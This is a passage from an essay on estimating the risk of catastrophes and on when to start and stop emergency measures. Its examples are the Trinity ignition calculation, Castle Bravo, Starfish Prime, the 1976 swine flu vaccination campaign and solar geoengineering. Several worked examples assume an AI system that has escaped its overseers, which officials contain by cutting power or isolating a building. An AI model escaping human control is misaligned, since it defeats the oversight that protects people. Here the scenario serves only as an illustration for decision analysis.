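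Later work supported their conclusion. Wiescher and Langanke report that physicists at Oak Ridge, another American nuclear laboratory, built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the missing fusion rates, and found them lower than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that deliberately starting such a reaction in the oceans would require both a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

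### Who checked the calculation

Everyone who examined Teller's idea before the test worked on the bomb. They were excellent physicists, and Bethe was among the world's leading experts on fusion, but they shared data and a wartime goal. Bethe told Horgan that even Compton never saw Bethe's own calculations or Konopinski's better ones. Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), found no evidence that the scientists had raised the question with the US government's civilian leaders. Outsiders could not check LA-602 until it was declassified in the 1970s.

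In March 1946, when the United States was planning an underwater test, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the water. Bridgman worked on high pressures and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He objected to reasoning that would justify even a slight risk of so great a catastrophe, and feared that the public would turn against science if it later learned that the case for safety had been weak. Officials forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, but it is unclear whether it changed anything.

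Many accounts say the physicists calculated the odds of destroying the world. The claim comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton would proceed only if the chance was less than three in a million. Horgan gives the calculated odds as slightly less than one in three million. The first figure is nine times the second. In a world of about 2.3 billion people, the first implies roughly 6,900 expected deaths and the second about 770.

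Neither figure is good evidence of what the physicists believed. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations closely match Compton's 1956 memoir. LA-602 gives only a ratio between two rates, not a probability of ignition.

Soon after the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", Time reported. He later insisted that it was impossible, not a matter of probabilities. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to stress that the physicists had become more certain.

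### The fallout from Trinity

Trinity's actual side effect was radioactive fallout, and the planners knew about the risk beforehand. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2024), two Los Alamos scientists warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force their evacuation.

As a small trial before the Trinity test, the planners blew up about 100 tons of TNT threaded with tubes of radioactive solution on 7 May 1945. Carr (2021) reports in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that about 98% of the radioactive material went up into the air, far more than they had predicted. Oppenheimer nevertheless wrote about three weeks before Trinity that no community would receive a serious dose, even on the most extreme assumptions. He also thought nobody outside the controlled area would be measurably exposed.

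An evacuation unit of 144 soldiers stood ready with vehicles and supplies. Officials planned to evacuate people if their total radiation exposure reached 60 to 100 roentgens. This total included only radiation from outside the body, not from dust that people might breathe in or swallow.

The Trinity test contaminated more than 1,100 square miles of New Mexico. Army intelligence agents had tried to map everyone living within 40 miles, but they missed several ranch families, according to *Safety and the Trinity Test*, a US Department of Energy history. One of these families, grandparents and their grandson, lived near what monitors came to call Hot Canyon. The planners had also overlooked young girls at a nearby camp. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, reported that no house his teams had investigated had received a dangerous amount of radiation, but he advised holding any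 similar test at least 150 miles from any inhabitants.

Researchers at the National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout caused 9.7% of thyroid cancers among people who lived in New Mexico in 1945, but only 0.3% of all cancers in that group. The planners were right about the possibility that would have killed everyone, but too optimistic about fallout, the side effect they expected. Their maps left out some families, and better nuclear physics would not have corrected that omission.

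The tests also produced radioactive carbon-14, which forms when neutrons from nuclear explosions react with nitrogen in the atmosphere. This effect was outside the scope of LA-602 because it posed no risk of ignition. Wiescher and Langanke write that testing had doubled the relative concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s.

### The reaction missing from the Castle Bravo model

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that the bomb's designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* gives the prediction as 4 to 6 megatons.

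The error concerned the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the rarer natural form of lithium, the reaction produces tritium, which fuses easily with deuterium. The designers relied on this reaction and treated the more common lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb, as almost inert. But a fast neutron can break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium fed the fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

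Ord and colleagues call this a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying theory but left out an important reaction. Contributors to Robert P's physics forum thread, *How much risk with first nuclear explosion test?*, disagree about whether the omission was an oversight or something nobody could have known about at the time. A second team might have caught an oversight, but if nobody had measured the reaction under the right conditions, only an experiment would have revealed it.

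Fallout reached inhabited atolls to the east. The American authorities moved 236 islanders and 28 of their own personnel to another island. The 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, fell ill although they had been outside the declared danger zone, and one died that September.

The error in the predicted yield explains only part of this harm. A 6-megaton bomb would also have produced a great deal of fallout, and the authorities went ahead although the winds had become less favourable. They had moved the people of Rongelap, the worst-affected inhabited atoll, before tests in 1946, but evacuated them only about two days after the Bravo explosion. Moving them beforehand would have protected them whether the excess fallout came from the yield, the wind or something else.

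*Experiment in Annihilation* claims that a hydrogen explosion in November 1952 released more than five times the energy its makers predicted. If so, the designers already had evidence that their predictions could be far off, and their predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons was too narrow.

### Starfish Prime's effects in space and in Hawaii

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. One question beforehand was how the explosion would affect the Van Allen belts, regions where the Earth's magnetic field traps charged particles. Physicists expected the field to also trap some of the electrons the explosion released.

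Their evidence came from 1958, when the United States set off three small bombs high above the South Atlantic in a series called Argus. Each created a thin shell of trapped electrons that faded within weeks. Critics such as the British astronomer Bernard Lovell objected to repeating the experiment with a much larger bomb. The American government assured the public that any disturbance would be small and temporary. President Kennedy told reporters that James Van Allen, who had discovered the radiation belts, did not expect the test to affect them.

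The explosion created an intense artificial belt of electrons, some of which remained for about five years. The electrons damaged the solar cells and electronics of satellites, and at least six satellites failed over the following months. They included Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, and Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the test. Soviet high-altitude tests that autumn added more electrons, so Starfish may not have been the only cause of the later failures.

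The other surprise was an electromagnetic pulse, a very short, powerful burst of radio waves that can drive damaging currents through wires. Physicists knew that nuclear explosions produced such pulses, but this one was too strong for many instruments to measure. About 1,400 kilometres away in Hawaii, some 300 streetlights went out, burglar alarms sounded and a telephone link between islands failed. Charles Vittitoe of Sandia National Laboratories concluded in 1989 that the pulse could explain the streetlight failures. The damage was minor and most of the power supply kept working, but people have since proposed using such a pulse deliberately against an escaped AI system.

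Physicists had underestimated the pulse because their models left out an important part of the mechanism. Gamma rays from a high-altitude explosion knock electrons out of the air below, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them emit radio waves almost in step. Conrad Longmire, a physicist at Los Alamos, worked this out after the test. Physicists had misjudged the scale of the belt even though they had the right mechanism for it.

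### The chance that the calculation is wrong

When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they give the probability that it will happen if their argument is sound. Ord and colleagues show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

X is the disaster, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is flawed. The first is multiplied by the probability that the argument is sound, and the second by the probability that it is flawed.

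Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. Readers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. The sum is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a further calculation that lowered the first figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

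When Bethe claimed that ignition was impossible, he was in effect saying that P(X|A) is zero. The total probability can still be above zero if the argument might be wrong and there is some risk if it is. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case. A physicist put the chance of a disaster from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, at less than one in 10<sup>40</sup>. That figure cannot be the whole risk, because no argument about new physics is reliable enough to support so small a total.

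Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three:

- **Theory:** the background science is inadequate. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin estimated from its heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat.
- **Model:** the science is adequate but someone applies it wrongly or leaves something out, as with the lithium at Castle Bravo.
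- **Calculation:** someone makes a mistake in the sums or the software. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The chance that the whole argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, multiplied by the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, multiplied by the chance that the calculation is correct. With invented figures of 99.9%, 99% and 99.8%, the result is about 98.7%, which leaves a 1.3% chance of a flaw.

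Real error rates are hard to find. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model that estimates that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would deserve retraction if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Papers can contain serious errors without being retracted. Long arguments give more opportunities for mistakes. An influential safety analysis for an American particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, used about 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

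That accelerator's safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a serious danger.

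### Whether the correction inflates every risk

A critic of almost any activity could use the formula to produce an alarming number, because nobody can prove that an argument has no flaws, and the critic can choose a high figure for the risk if the argument is flawed. The table shows how the total risk depends on that figure when the original estimate is one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
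|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |

Past error rates can help estimate the first column but are little use for the second. Ord and colleagues admit that P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, is usually harder to estimate, but they hold that anyone who wants to use a low value must justify it. For the Large Hadron Collider, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong. Since the disaster would kill at least 6.5 billion people, P(X|not A) would have to be below about 0.15%, and they think it would be bold to assume this without further argument.

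That may be too demanding, because most flaws are harmless. Even if LA-602 had misjudged the fusion rate tenfold in either direction, the atmosphere would still have been safe at the temperatures that Trinity reached. It could have ignited only if LA-602 had underestimated the danger by more than the whole safety margin. A fair estimate of P(X|not A) therefore depends on the size of the margin and on how plausible the disaster was before anyone made the argument for safety.

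Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would prohibit even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that nobody knows of any way it could, so the risks of dropping it and of not dropping it cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the same worry as a form of Pascal's mugging. Teller's idea differed from the pencil case because it described a definite physical process that only an explosion could start.

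The correction can also lower an estimate. Suppose officials are 99.99% sure that an AI system has escaped, but there is a 5% chance that their reasoning is flawed, in which case the chance of an escape is only 30%. The combined probability of an escape is about 96.5%, so the chance of a false alarm rises from 0.01% to about 3.5%.

The correction matters most for tiny estimates, including those of a remedy's side effects. Engineers might put q, the chance that a measure causes its own disaster, at 0.01%. If there is a 5% chance that their model is wrong, and the risk would then be 10%, q rises to about 0.51%, which is enough to reverse the verdict in the earlier example.

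The formula also applies to the argument for using it. Ord and colleagues suppose a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that people should take safety reports at face value. The risk in their example would then be about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### Checks that make an estimate more reliable

A second team can repeat the calculation or, better, estimate the risk by a different method. If each team's estimate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and their errors are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Errors are rarely that independent. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a shared mistake, such as a missing entry in a table of nuclear reactions, the chance that both estimates are wrong is at least one in 10,000.

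Using different methods helps more than having more people use the same one. A 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments that they would not endanger the Earth. The first was that they would decay at once. The second was that a black hole would have to lose its electric charge to be dangerous, and any that survived could not do so. The third was that even stable, neutral black holes would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see. The conclusion would be wrong only if all three arguments failed.

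Reviewers should also have less to gain from a particular answer. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the teams criticise each other's work over several rounds. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* argues for review by courts. But outsiders need access to the data and enough knowledge to use it. Bridgman asked a fair question in his letter about who should accept such a risk, but the letter could not have corrected an error in LA-602. Van Allen had the knowledge and was not a bomb designer, but he was still too reassuring about Starfish.

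Observations of nature can sometimes limit the estimate of a risk in a way that depends less on the details of a model. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any accelerator can produce, without destroying them. To use this as evidence that accelerators are safe, physicists have to show that the natural collisions are similar enough to the artificial ones. The products of a cosmic-ray collision usually fly away at great speed, while those of an accelerator may move slowly enough to stay in the Earth, so the Moon's survival alone doesn't show that accelerators are safe. The 2008 analysis therefore used very dense stars, which could stop even fast-moving black holes.

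Small trials can reveal mistakes with little harm, provided the dangerous mechanism also operates on a small scale. The TNT explosion before Trinity showed how high the dust would rise, but not how an atomic fireball would behave. The 1952 hydrogen bomb used liquid deuterium, so testing it could not have exposed the error about lithium. The Argus bombs showed that the Earth's magnetic field would trap electrons, but each was hundreds of times smaller than Starfish. A test of intermediate size, with instruments already in orbit, would have shown more about how the belt of trapped electrons grew with the size of the bomb.

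## Deciding when to start a measure and whether it can be stopped

The physicists who studied nuclear tests had months to check their estimates, but most emergency measures start with an alert that someone has to accept or dismiss quickly. Officials can prepare by agreeing on a trigger, the evidence that will start the measure. Choosing a trigger is difficult because even a very accurate test can produce mostly false alarms.

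### Why an accurate test can give mostly false alarms

Suppose one alert in a thousand concerns a real danger, and a test catches 99% of real dangers but wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts. Out of 100,000 alerts, 100 are real, and the test catches 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. So only 99 of the 1,098 positive results, or about 9%, concern real dangers.

| Share of alerts that are real | Real dangers caught per 100,000 alerts | False alarms per 100,000 alerts | Chance that a positive result is real |
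|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 10 | About 1,000 | 1% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. To interpret a positive result, officials also need to know what share of the alerts they receive are about real dangers, and for a new kind of danger they may have no records from which to estimate it.

A 9% chance of a real danger may justify a mild measure. In an earlier example, cutting the power to a whole site to stop an escaped AI system would prevent 900 expected deaths and kill 50 bystanders, while isolating one building would prevent 850 and kill five. Those figures assumed that the system had escaped. If the chance of that is 9%, isolating the building prevents about 77 expected deaths and cutting the power about 81. The officials should isolate the building, because cutting the power would kill 45 more bystanders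 to prevent about four more deaths.

They could then run a second test. If it is as accurate as the first, makes errors independently of it, and is also positive, the chance of a real escape rises to about 91%. If both tests rely on the same faulty sensor, the second adds almost no information. Waiting for two positive results also means missing about 2% of real dangers instead of 1%.

### The outbreak at Fort Dix

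In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study requested by the US health secretary, describes how the state's chief epidemiologist, Martin Goldfield, bet the senior army doctor that the illness was influenza. The army doctor sent samples to the state laboratory, which found the Victoria strain, the usual influenza of the time, in some but couldn't identify the virus in others. Goldfield sent those to the Center for Disease Control (CDC), a federal agency in Atlanta. On 12 February the CDC's laboratory chief reported swine flu in four recruits. One of them had refused to go to hospital, gone on an overnight hike and died.

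Scientists thought that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it. Leading specialists also believed that a change this large in the influenza virus's surface proteins always led to a pandemic, and that such changes happened about once a decade. The last one had been in 1968.

Investigators found 13 sick recruits and used blood tests to estimate how many others had caught the virus. Neustadt and Fineberg report up to 500. David Sencer, the CDC's director in 1976, and Donald Millar, who managed the programme there, put the number at more than 200 in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a recollection by the head of the federal infectious disease institute at the time, gives about 200 infections and describes the illness as mostly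 mild. By March nobody had found the virus spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

Nobody knew how often a pig virus infected a few people and then died out. According to Sencer and Millar, doctors had documented two human infections in 1974 and 1975, both in people who had been close to pigs. Earlier outbreaks like the one at Fort Dix might have gone unnoticed. The officials therefore could not estimate how often such an outbreak was a false alarm.

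### How President Ford came to approve mass vaccination

The CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March. Neustadt and Fineberg found that most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but that none of them argued for a figure at the meeting. The committee faced a deadline because manufacturers, who grew influenza vaccine in fertilised eggs, had just finished the year's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not resume production for several months.

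Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee, wanted to make the vaccine but wait for more evidence before using it. He thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into people, especially 200 million of them. A *New York Times* reporter who attended remembered him asking at what point they would stop preparing to immunise everybody and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

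Sencer, who chaired the meeting, had already discussed storing the vaccine with his staff and rejected the idea. A vaccine takes about two weeks to produce immunity, while influenza makes people ill within days of infection. The staff feared that air travellers would spread the virus across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people.

Three days later Sencer finished a memorandum in which he called the choice "go or no go". He listed four options, from doing nothing to a joint programme of federal agencies, states and private doctors. He recommended the joint programme, which would cost $134 million and aim to immunise 213 million people in three months.

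The danger sounded more certain each time the warning was passed on. Sencer's memorandum described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and mentioned the deaths of 1918. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that committee members may have applied their low odds, 2% to 20%, separately to the virus spreading and to its being severe. If so, their odds of another 1918 were between 1 in 2,500 (2% × 2%) and 1 in 25 (20% × 20%).

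Ford's advisers told him the probability was unknown. On 24 March he met scientists including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, rivals who had each developed a polio vaccine. Nobody had invited Alexander. Ford asked for a show of hands, and everyone raised theirs. He asked for objections and heard none, then offered to see anyone with doubts privately and waited in the Oval Office. One of the experts later regretted not telling him to delay vaccination until they were sure the threat was real. Ford announced that afternoon that he would ask Congress for money to vaccinate everyone in the country. He later told Neustadt and Fineberg that he thought "you ought to gamble on the side of caution".

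Nobody warned him about serious side effects. Michael Hattwick, who ran the CDC's surveillance for the programme, expected the vaccine to cause some neurological illness but didn't know how much. He thought Guillain-Barré syndrome was one of three likely forms. The syndrome causes weakness that usually spreads upwards through the body and, in severe cases, can stop a patient breathing.

By June, field trials had shown that one dose didn't work well in children, and there had still been no second outbreak. Sabin now wanted to store the vaccine and train local volunteers who could immunise a whole area in a day or two. CDC officials replied that a vaccination campaign would take two or three months, while a pandemic strain could spread widely in less than two. Neustadt and Fineberg question some of the staff's assumptions, such as that emergency clinics would close one day a week. One state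 commissioner told them that his state could have finished in six weeks.

State officials also said that their plans had gone too far to change. This persuaded at least one committee member who had found Alexander's view impressive.

### The vaccination campaign and its halt

Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not bottle the vaccine until Congress acted on liability in August. Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died shortly after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic. The county and nine states suspended vaccination.

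The deaths were probably a coincidence. Millar estimated that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. If a million people of that age had been vaccinated, 100 to 120 would have died within a day from other causes. Officials had expected such deaths but had not prepared the public for them, partly because they feared a warning would discourage people from getting vaccinated. Laboratory tests cleared the vaccine, and most of the states that had stopped vaccinating soon announced they would resume.

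In the third week of November, a Minnesota doctor reported a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination. Denton Peterson, the state's immunisation officer, called the CDC, but a doctor there showed no interest in a single case. Within a week Peterson learned of three more, one of them fatal. Reports also came from Alabama and New Jersey.

These cases proved little by themselves, because about 5,000 Americans developed the syndrome every year, or nearly 100 a week. Sencer and Millar say epidemiologists had to find out whether vaccinated people had more cases than expected, and whether any excess came only from searching harder for cases. CDC staff surveyed neurologists in 11 states and compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

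By January 1977 the risk seemed to be 11 times as high after vaccination, but it was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death was about 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million people, these rates imply about 380 cases and 20 deaths. Two later medical reviews, *Vaccine Hesitancy* and *Lighting Strikes Twice*, give a similar figure of one additional case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The second reports a much lower rate of one to three cases per million for the 2009 pandemic vaccine. Sencer and Millar accept that there was an apparent excess of cases in 1976 but say it remains unclear whether the vaccine caused it.

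Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December, before they had these figures. Everyone had to sign a consent form, which couldn't state a risk that nobody had measured. Sencer recommended a halt, and Ford agreed. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine in about ten weeks, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. Only one further case of swine flu without a direct link to pigs had appeared, in Missouri.

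Halting the swine flu vaccine also meant withholding the Victoria flu vaccine meant for elderly and chronically ill people, because manufacturers had mixed the two. In late January 1977 Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home, and the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, released the mixed vaccine for people at high risk.

### Which decisions could have waited

Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer tied several decisions to a deadline that applied only to making the vaccine. The table separates them.

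| Decision | When someone had to take it | Evidence that might arrive first |
|---|---|---|
| Order eggs and make the vaccine | Within about two weeks in March | Very little |
| Choose doses for adults and children | Before vaccination | Field trials |
| Mix the two vaccines | Before bottling | Any second outbreak |
| Start vaccinating | When the vaccine was ready, in the event on 1 October | Any second outbreak, including during the southern winter |
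| Keep vaccinating | Every week from October | Side effects and any spread of the virus |

Neustadt and Fineberg would have ordered the vaccine in March and made vaccination depend on a trigger everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. They also recommend a broader version of Alexander's question, in which officials say in advance what evidence would change their plan and what they would do instead. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended formal reviews at fixed points. Sencer replied that officials had reviewed the programme in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg answer that the reviewers had little to check the programme against, because nobody had written down the original assumptions.

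Sencer and Millar defend the decision to start vaccinating against swine flu early. Health officials feared that the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. Influenza vaccines had a good safety record, and the programme's direct cost of $137 million was small compared with the cost of a pandemic. Sencer and Millar argue that if swine flu had spread, the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed the small risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. They conclude that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake.

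A rough calculation gives them some support. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 60,000 Americans, about as many as the one in 1957, and vaccinating 200 million people would have prevented 70% of those deaths (the 70% is an invented figure). The vaccine would have saved 42,000 lives in a pandemic, but it would have killed about 100 people whether or not a pandemic came. On average, it would have saved more people than it killed if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.24%, far below the committee's range of 2% to 20%.

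Storing the vaccine would have avoided those 100 deaths if no pandemic came, but it would have reduced protection if one did. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, storage would have saved more lives only if the delay reduced protection by less than about 12%. If the chance was 0.5%, that limit rises to about 47%. The calculation uses a death rate that nobody knew in March, and it leaves out people who were paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome but survived.

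The officials therefore had a reasonable case for preparing to vaccinate everyone, and perhaps for starting before a second outbreak. But they gained nothing by committing in March to vaccinate in October. If they had waited to decide until the vaccine was ready, they could have used six more months of evidence without delaying any injections. Sencer and Millar themselves say that the decision to begin vaccination on the basis of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate. They also concede that the programme was harder to change or stop because it was a presidential initiative.

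Neustadt and Fineberg count damage to the CDC's credibility among the programme's harms. People who distrust a health agency may ignore its next warning. Some of the CDC's staff had worried in March that people would accuse them of raising a false alarm, but Neustadt and Fineberg found no sign that Sencer or his superiors had considered the risk to the agency's reputation.

### Cooling the planet with reflective particles

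Officials could stop vaccinating in a day, but stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposed way to cool the planet with reflective particles, would be much harder to stop safely. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or another substance about 20 kilometres above the ground. Sulphur dioxide turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflect a small part of the sunlight back into space. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had this effect, and the world cooled by about half a degree Celsius for a year or more.

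The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Much of the carbon dioxide that warms the planet stays in the air for centuries. The droplets would offset the warming without removing its cause, and would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic.

The droplets help chemical reactions that destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light, and they add to air pollution when they sink to the ground. They could also change rainfall. Haywood and colleagues found in simulations in 2013 that injecting particles only in the Northern Hemisphere could cause drought in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara.

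Harding and colleagues (2024) compared some of these effects in deaths in *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*. They estimated that, in a world 2.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, using particles to cool the planet by 1°C would result in over 400,000 fewer deaths a year from heat and cold by 2080. This estimated benefit was about 13 times as large as the harm from air pollution and ozone loss.

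The range around that estimate runs from 2.7 million fewer deaths a year to 1.2 million more. According to Breakthrough Energy's *Geoengineering quantified*, the researchers put the probability that the benefits exceed the risks at 61%. Much of the doubt concerns cold regions, where cooling might increase deaths. Harding and colleagues found that many hot, poor regions would gain while some cold, rich ones would lose, so the total doesn't show whether the measure would be fair to the people it harmed.

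The model also represented the cooling by dimming the sun, which leaves out some of the ways particles scatter and absorb light. Simulations that include the particles suggest the net change in deaths from air pollution would be small and could go in either direction. Harding and colleagues say their comparison of risks isn't comprehensive, and it doesn't cover what would happen if the injections suddenly stopped.

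### Termination shock

Suppose particles have been offsetting 1°C of warming for decades while greenhouse gases have continued to build up. If the flights stop, the particles disappear within a year or two, and most of the warming they offset could return within a decade or two. Temperatures would then rise several times as fast as the recent rate of about 0.2°C to 0.3°C per decade. Researchers call this termination shock. Jones and colleagues (2013) simulated a sudden stop in 11 climate models, and all of them showed rapid warming. Farmers, cities and wild species would have much less time to adapt than if the same warming had happened gradually.

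Scientists broadly agree on this mechanism but disagree about how likely a sudden stop is. Parker and Irvine argued in 2018 that people could prevent most shocks fairly easily. The particles last long enough that countries would have some months to resume the flights before temperatures rose much. Several countries could keep spare aircraft, and each would have a strong reason to use them if the main programme failed. If governments changed their minds, they could reduce the injections over decades.

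Their argument depends on at least one capable country surviving whatever stopped the flights. In 2013, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra described the opposite case, a "double catastrophe" in which a war or pandemic that caused societies to collapse could also end the injections. The survivors would then face rapid warming when they were least able to cope with it. Spare aircraft would help little if nobody could fly or supply them.

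Nobody can measure the probability of such an event, but even a small annual risk matters in a long programme. A 0.1% chance of permanent failure each year adds up to nearly 10% over a century and 18% over two. Parker and Irvine's safeguards could make ordinary failures much rarer, but they offer less protection against the disasters that would make termination most harmful.

The danger of a sudden stop also depends on how much warming the particles offset. If they were offsetting only 0.2°C, stopping would bring back about as much warming as the world now experiences in a decade. It would be far worse if they were offsetting 2°C.

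### Preparing an option that everyone hopes to avoid

Some scientists want to study stratospheric particles now so that people can use them in an emergency. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen made an influential case for research in 2006, when he saw little sign that countries would cut emissions enough. Stephen Gardiner, who proposed the restricted version of maximin, set out the reasoning in 2010 in order to criticise it. In outline it runs as follows:

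1. Countries should cut emissions, but they are doing too little.
2. If this continues, a future generation may have to choose between warming that causes mass death and the use of stratospheric particles.
3. Both would be bad, but the particles may be the lesser evil.
4. That generation can use them competently only if research starts early enough.
5. Scientists should therefore start the research now.

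Gardiner objects that the present generation would be preparing for an emergency that it is causing and could still prevent. If it owes its successors help, he sees no reason to limit that help to such preparation, since it could also, for example, pay for adaptation or set money aside to compensate them. He also warns that people who benefit from high emissions have a motive to find the argument convincing, because research is a much smaller sacrifice for them than changing how they live. Even if a future generation is right to choose the lesser evil, it may have to live with having done something terrible.

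These are strong objections to offering research as a substitute for cutting emissions. But they don't show that a future generation would be better off without the research, because its emergency would be just as real however badly earlier generations had behaved.

A more direct reason to hesitate is that the research might make the emergency more likely, because governments that expect a rescue may do less to prevent it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the emergency has a 10% chance of happening without research, and that research would reduce deaths in it by 30%. Research then saves lives on average unless it raises the chance of the emergency above about 14.3%. Evidence on whether such research weakens support for cutting emissions is mixed.

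Storing influenza vaccine in 1976 could not have made a pandemic more likely, so the case for preparing was simpler. But the preparations created pressure to use the vaccine. In June, state officials said their plans had gone too far to change. A research programme that builds aircraft and employs thousands of people could create similar pressure.

Scientific advisers have generally supported research more readily than use. In December 2024 the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deployment and strict standards for research. Britain's Royal Society reviewed the evidence in November 2025 and concluded that reflecting sunlight could lower global temperatures but would mask climate change without treating its cause. It also found that uncoordinated use could make the climate worse in some regions. Keith Shine, who chaired the review, said the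 method clearly carried risks but that people might one day judge them less severe than the risks of warming.

### Planning the end before the start

In a staged measure, officials commit only to what the next deadline requires. Vaccination in 1976 could have started with 2 million people and then paused for four weeks, because the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome was highest in the two or three weeks after an injection. At the rate found later, the vaccine would have caused about 20 cases in this group, in addition to about four that would have occurred anyway. Doctors could have noticed the increase before another 38 million people received the vaccine.

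An ordinary trial would have been too small to reveal the side effect. With 5,000 volunteers, the chance of even one additional case would have been less than 5%, and a 95% chance would have required about 300,000 people. Sencer and Millar are therefore right that only mass use can reveal such rare effects, but mass use doesn't have to begin everywhere at once. The pause would have meant four weeks of lost protection, and officials could have cancelled it if a second outbreak had appeared.

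Staging works less well for stratospheric particles. Robock and colleagues argued in 2010 that a small trial couldn't reveal the effects on climate, because ordinary variations in weather would hide them. Scientists could still learn from small releases how the particles form and spread. While learning more, governments could also limit how much warming the particles offset, so that a sudden stop would remain tolerable.

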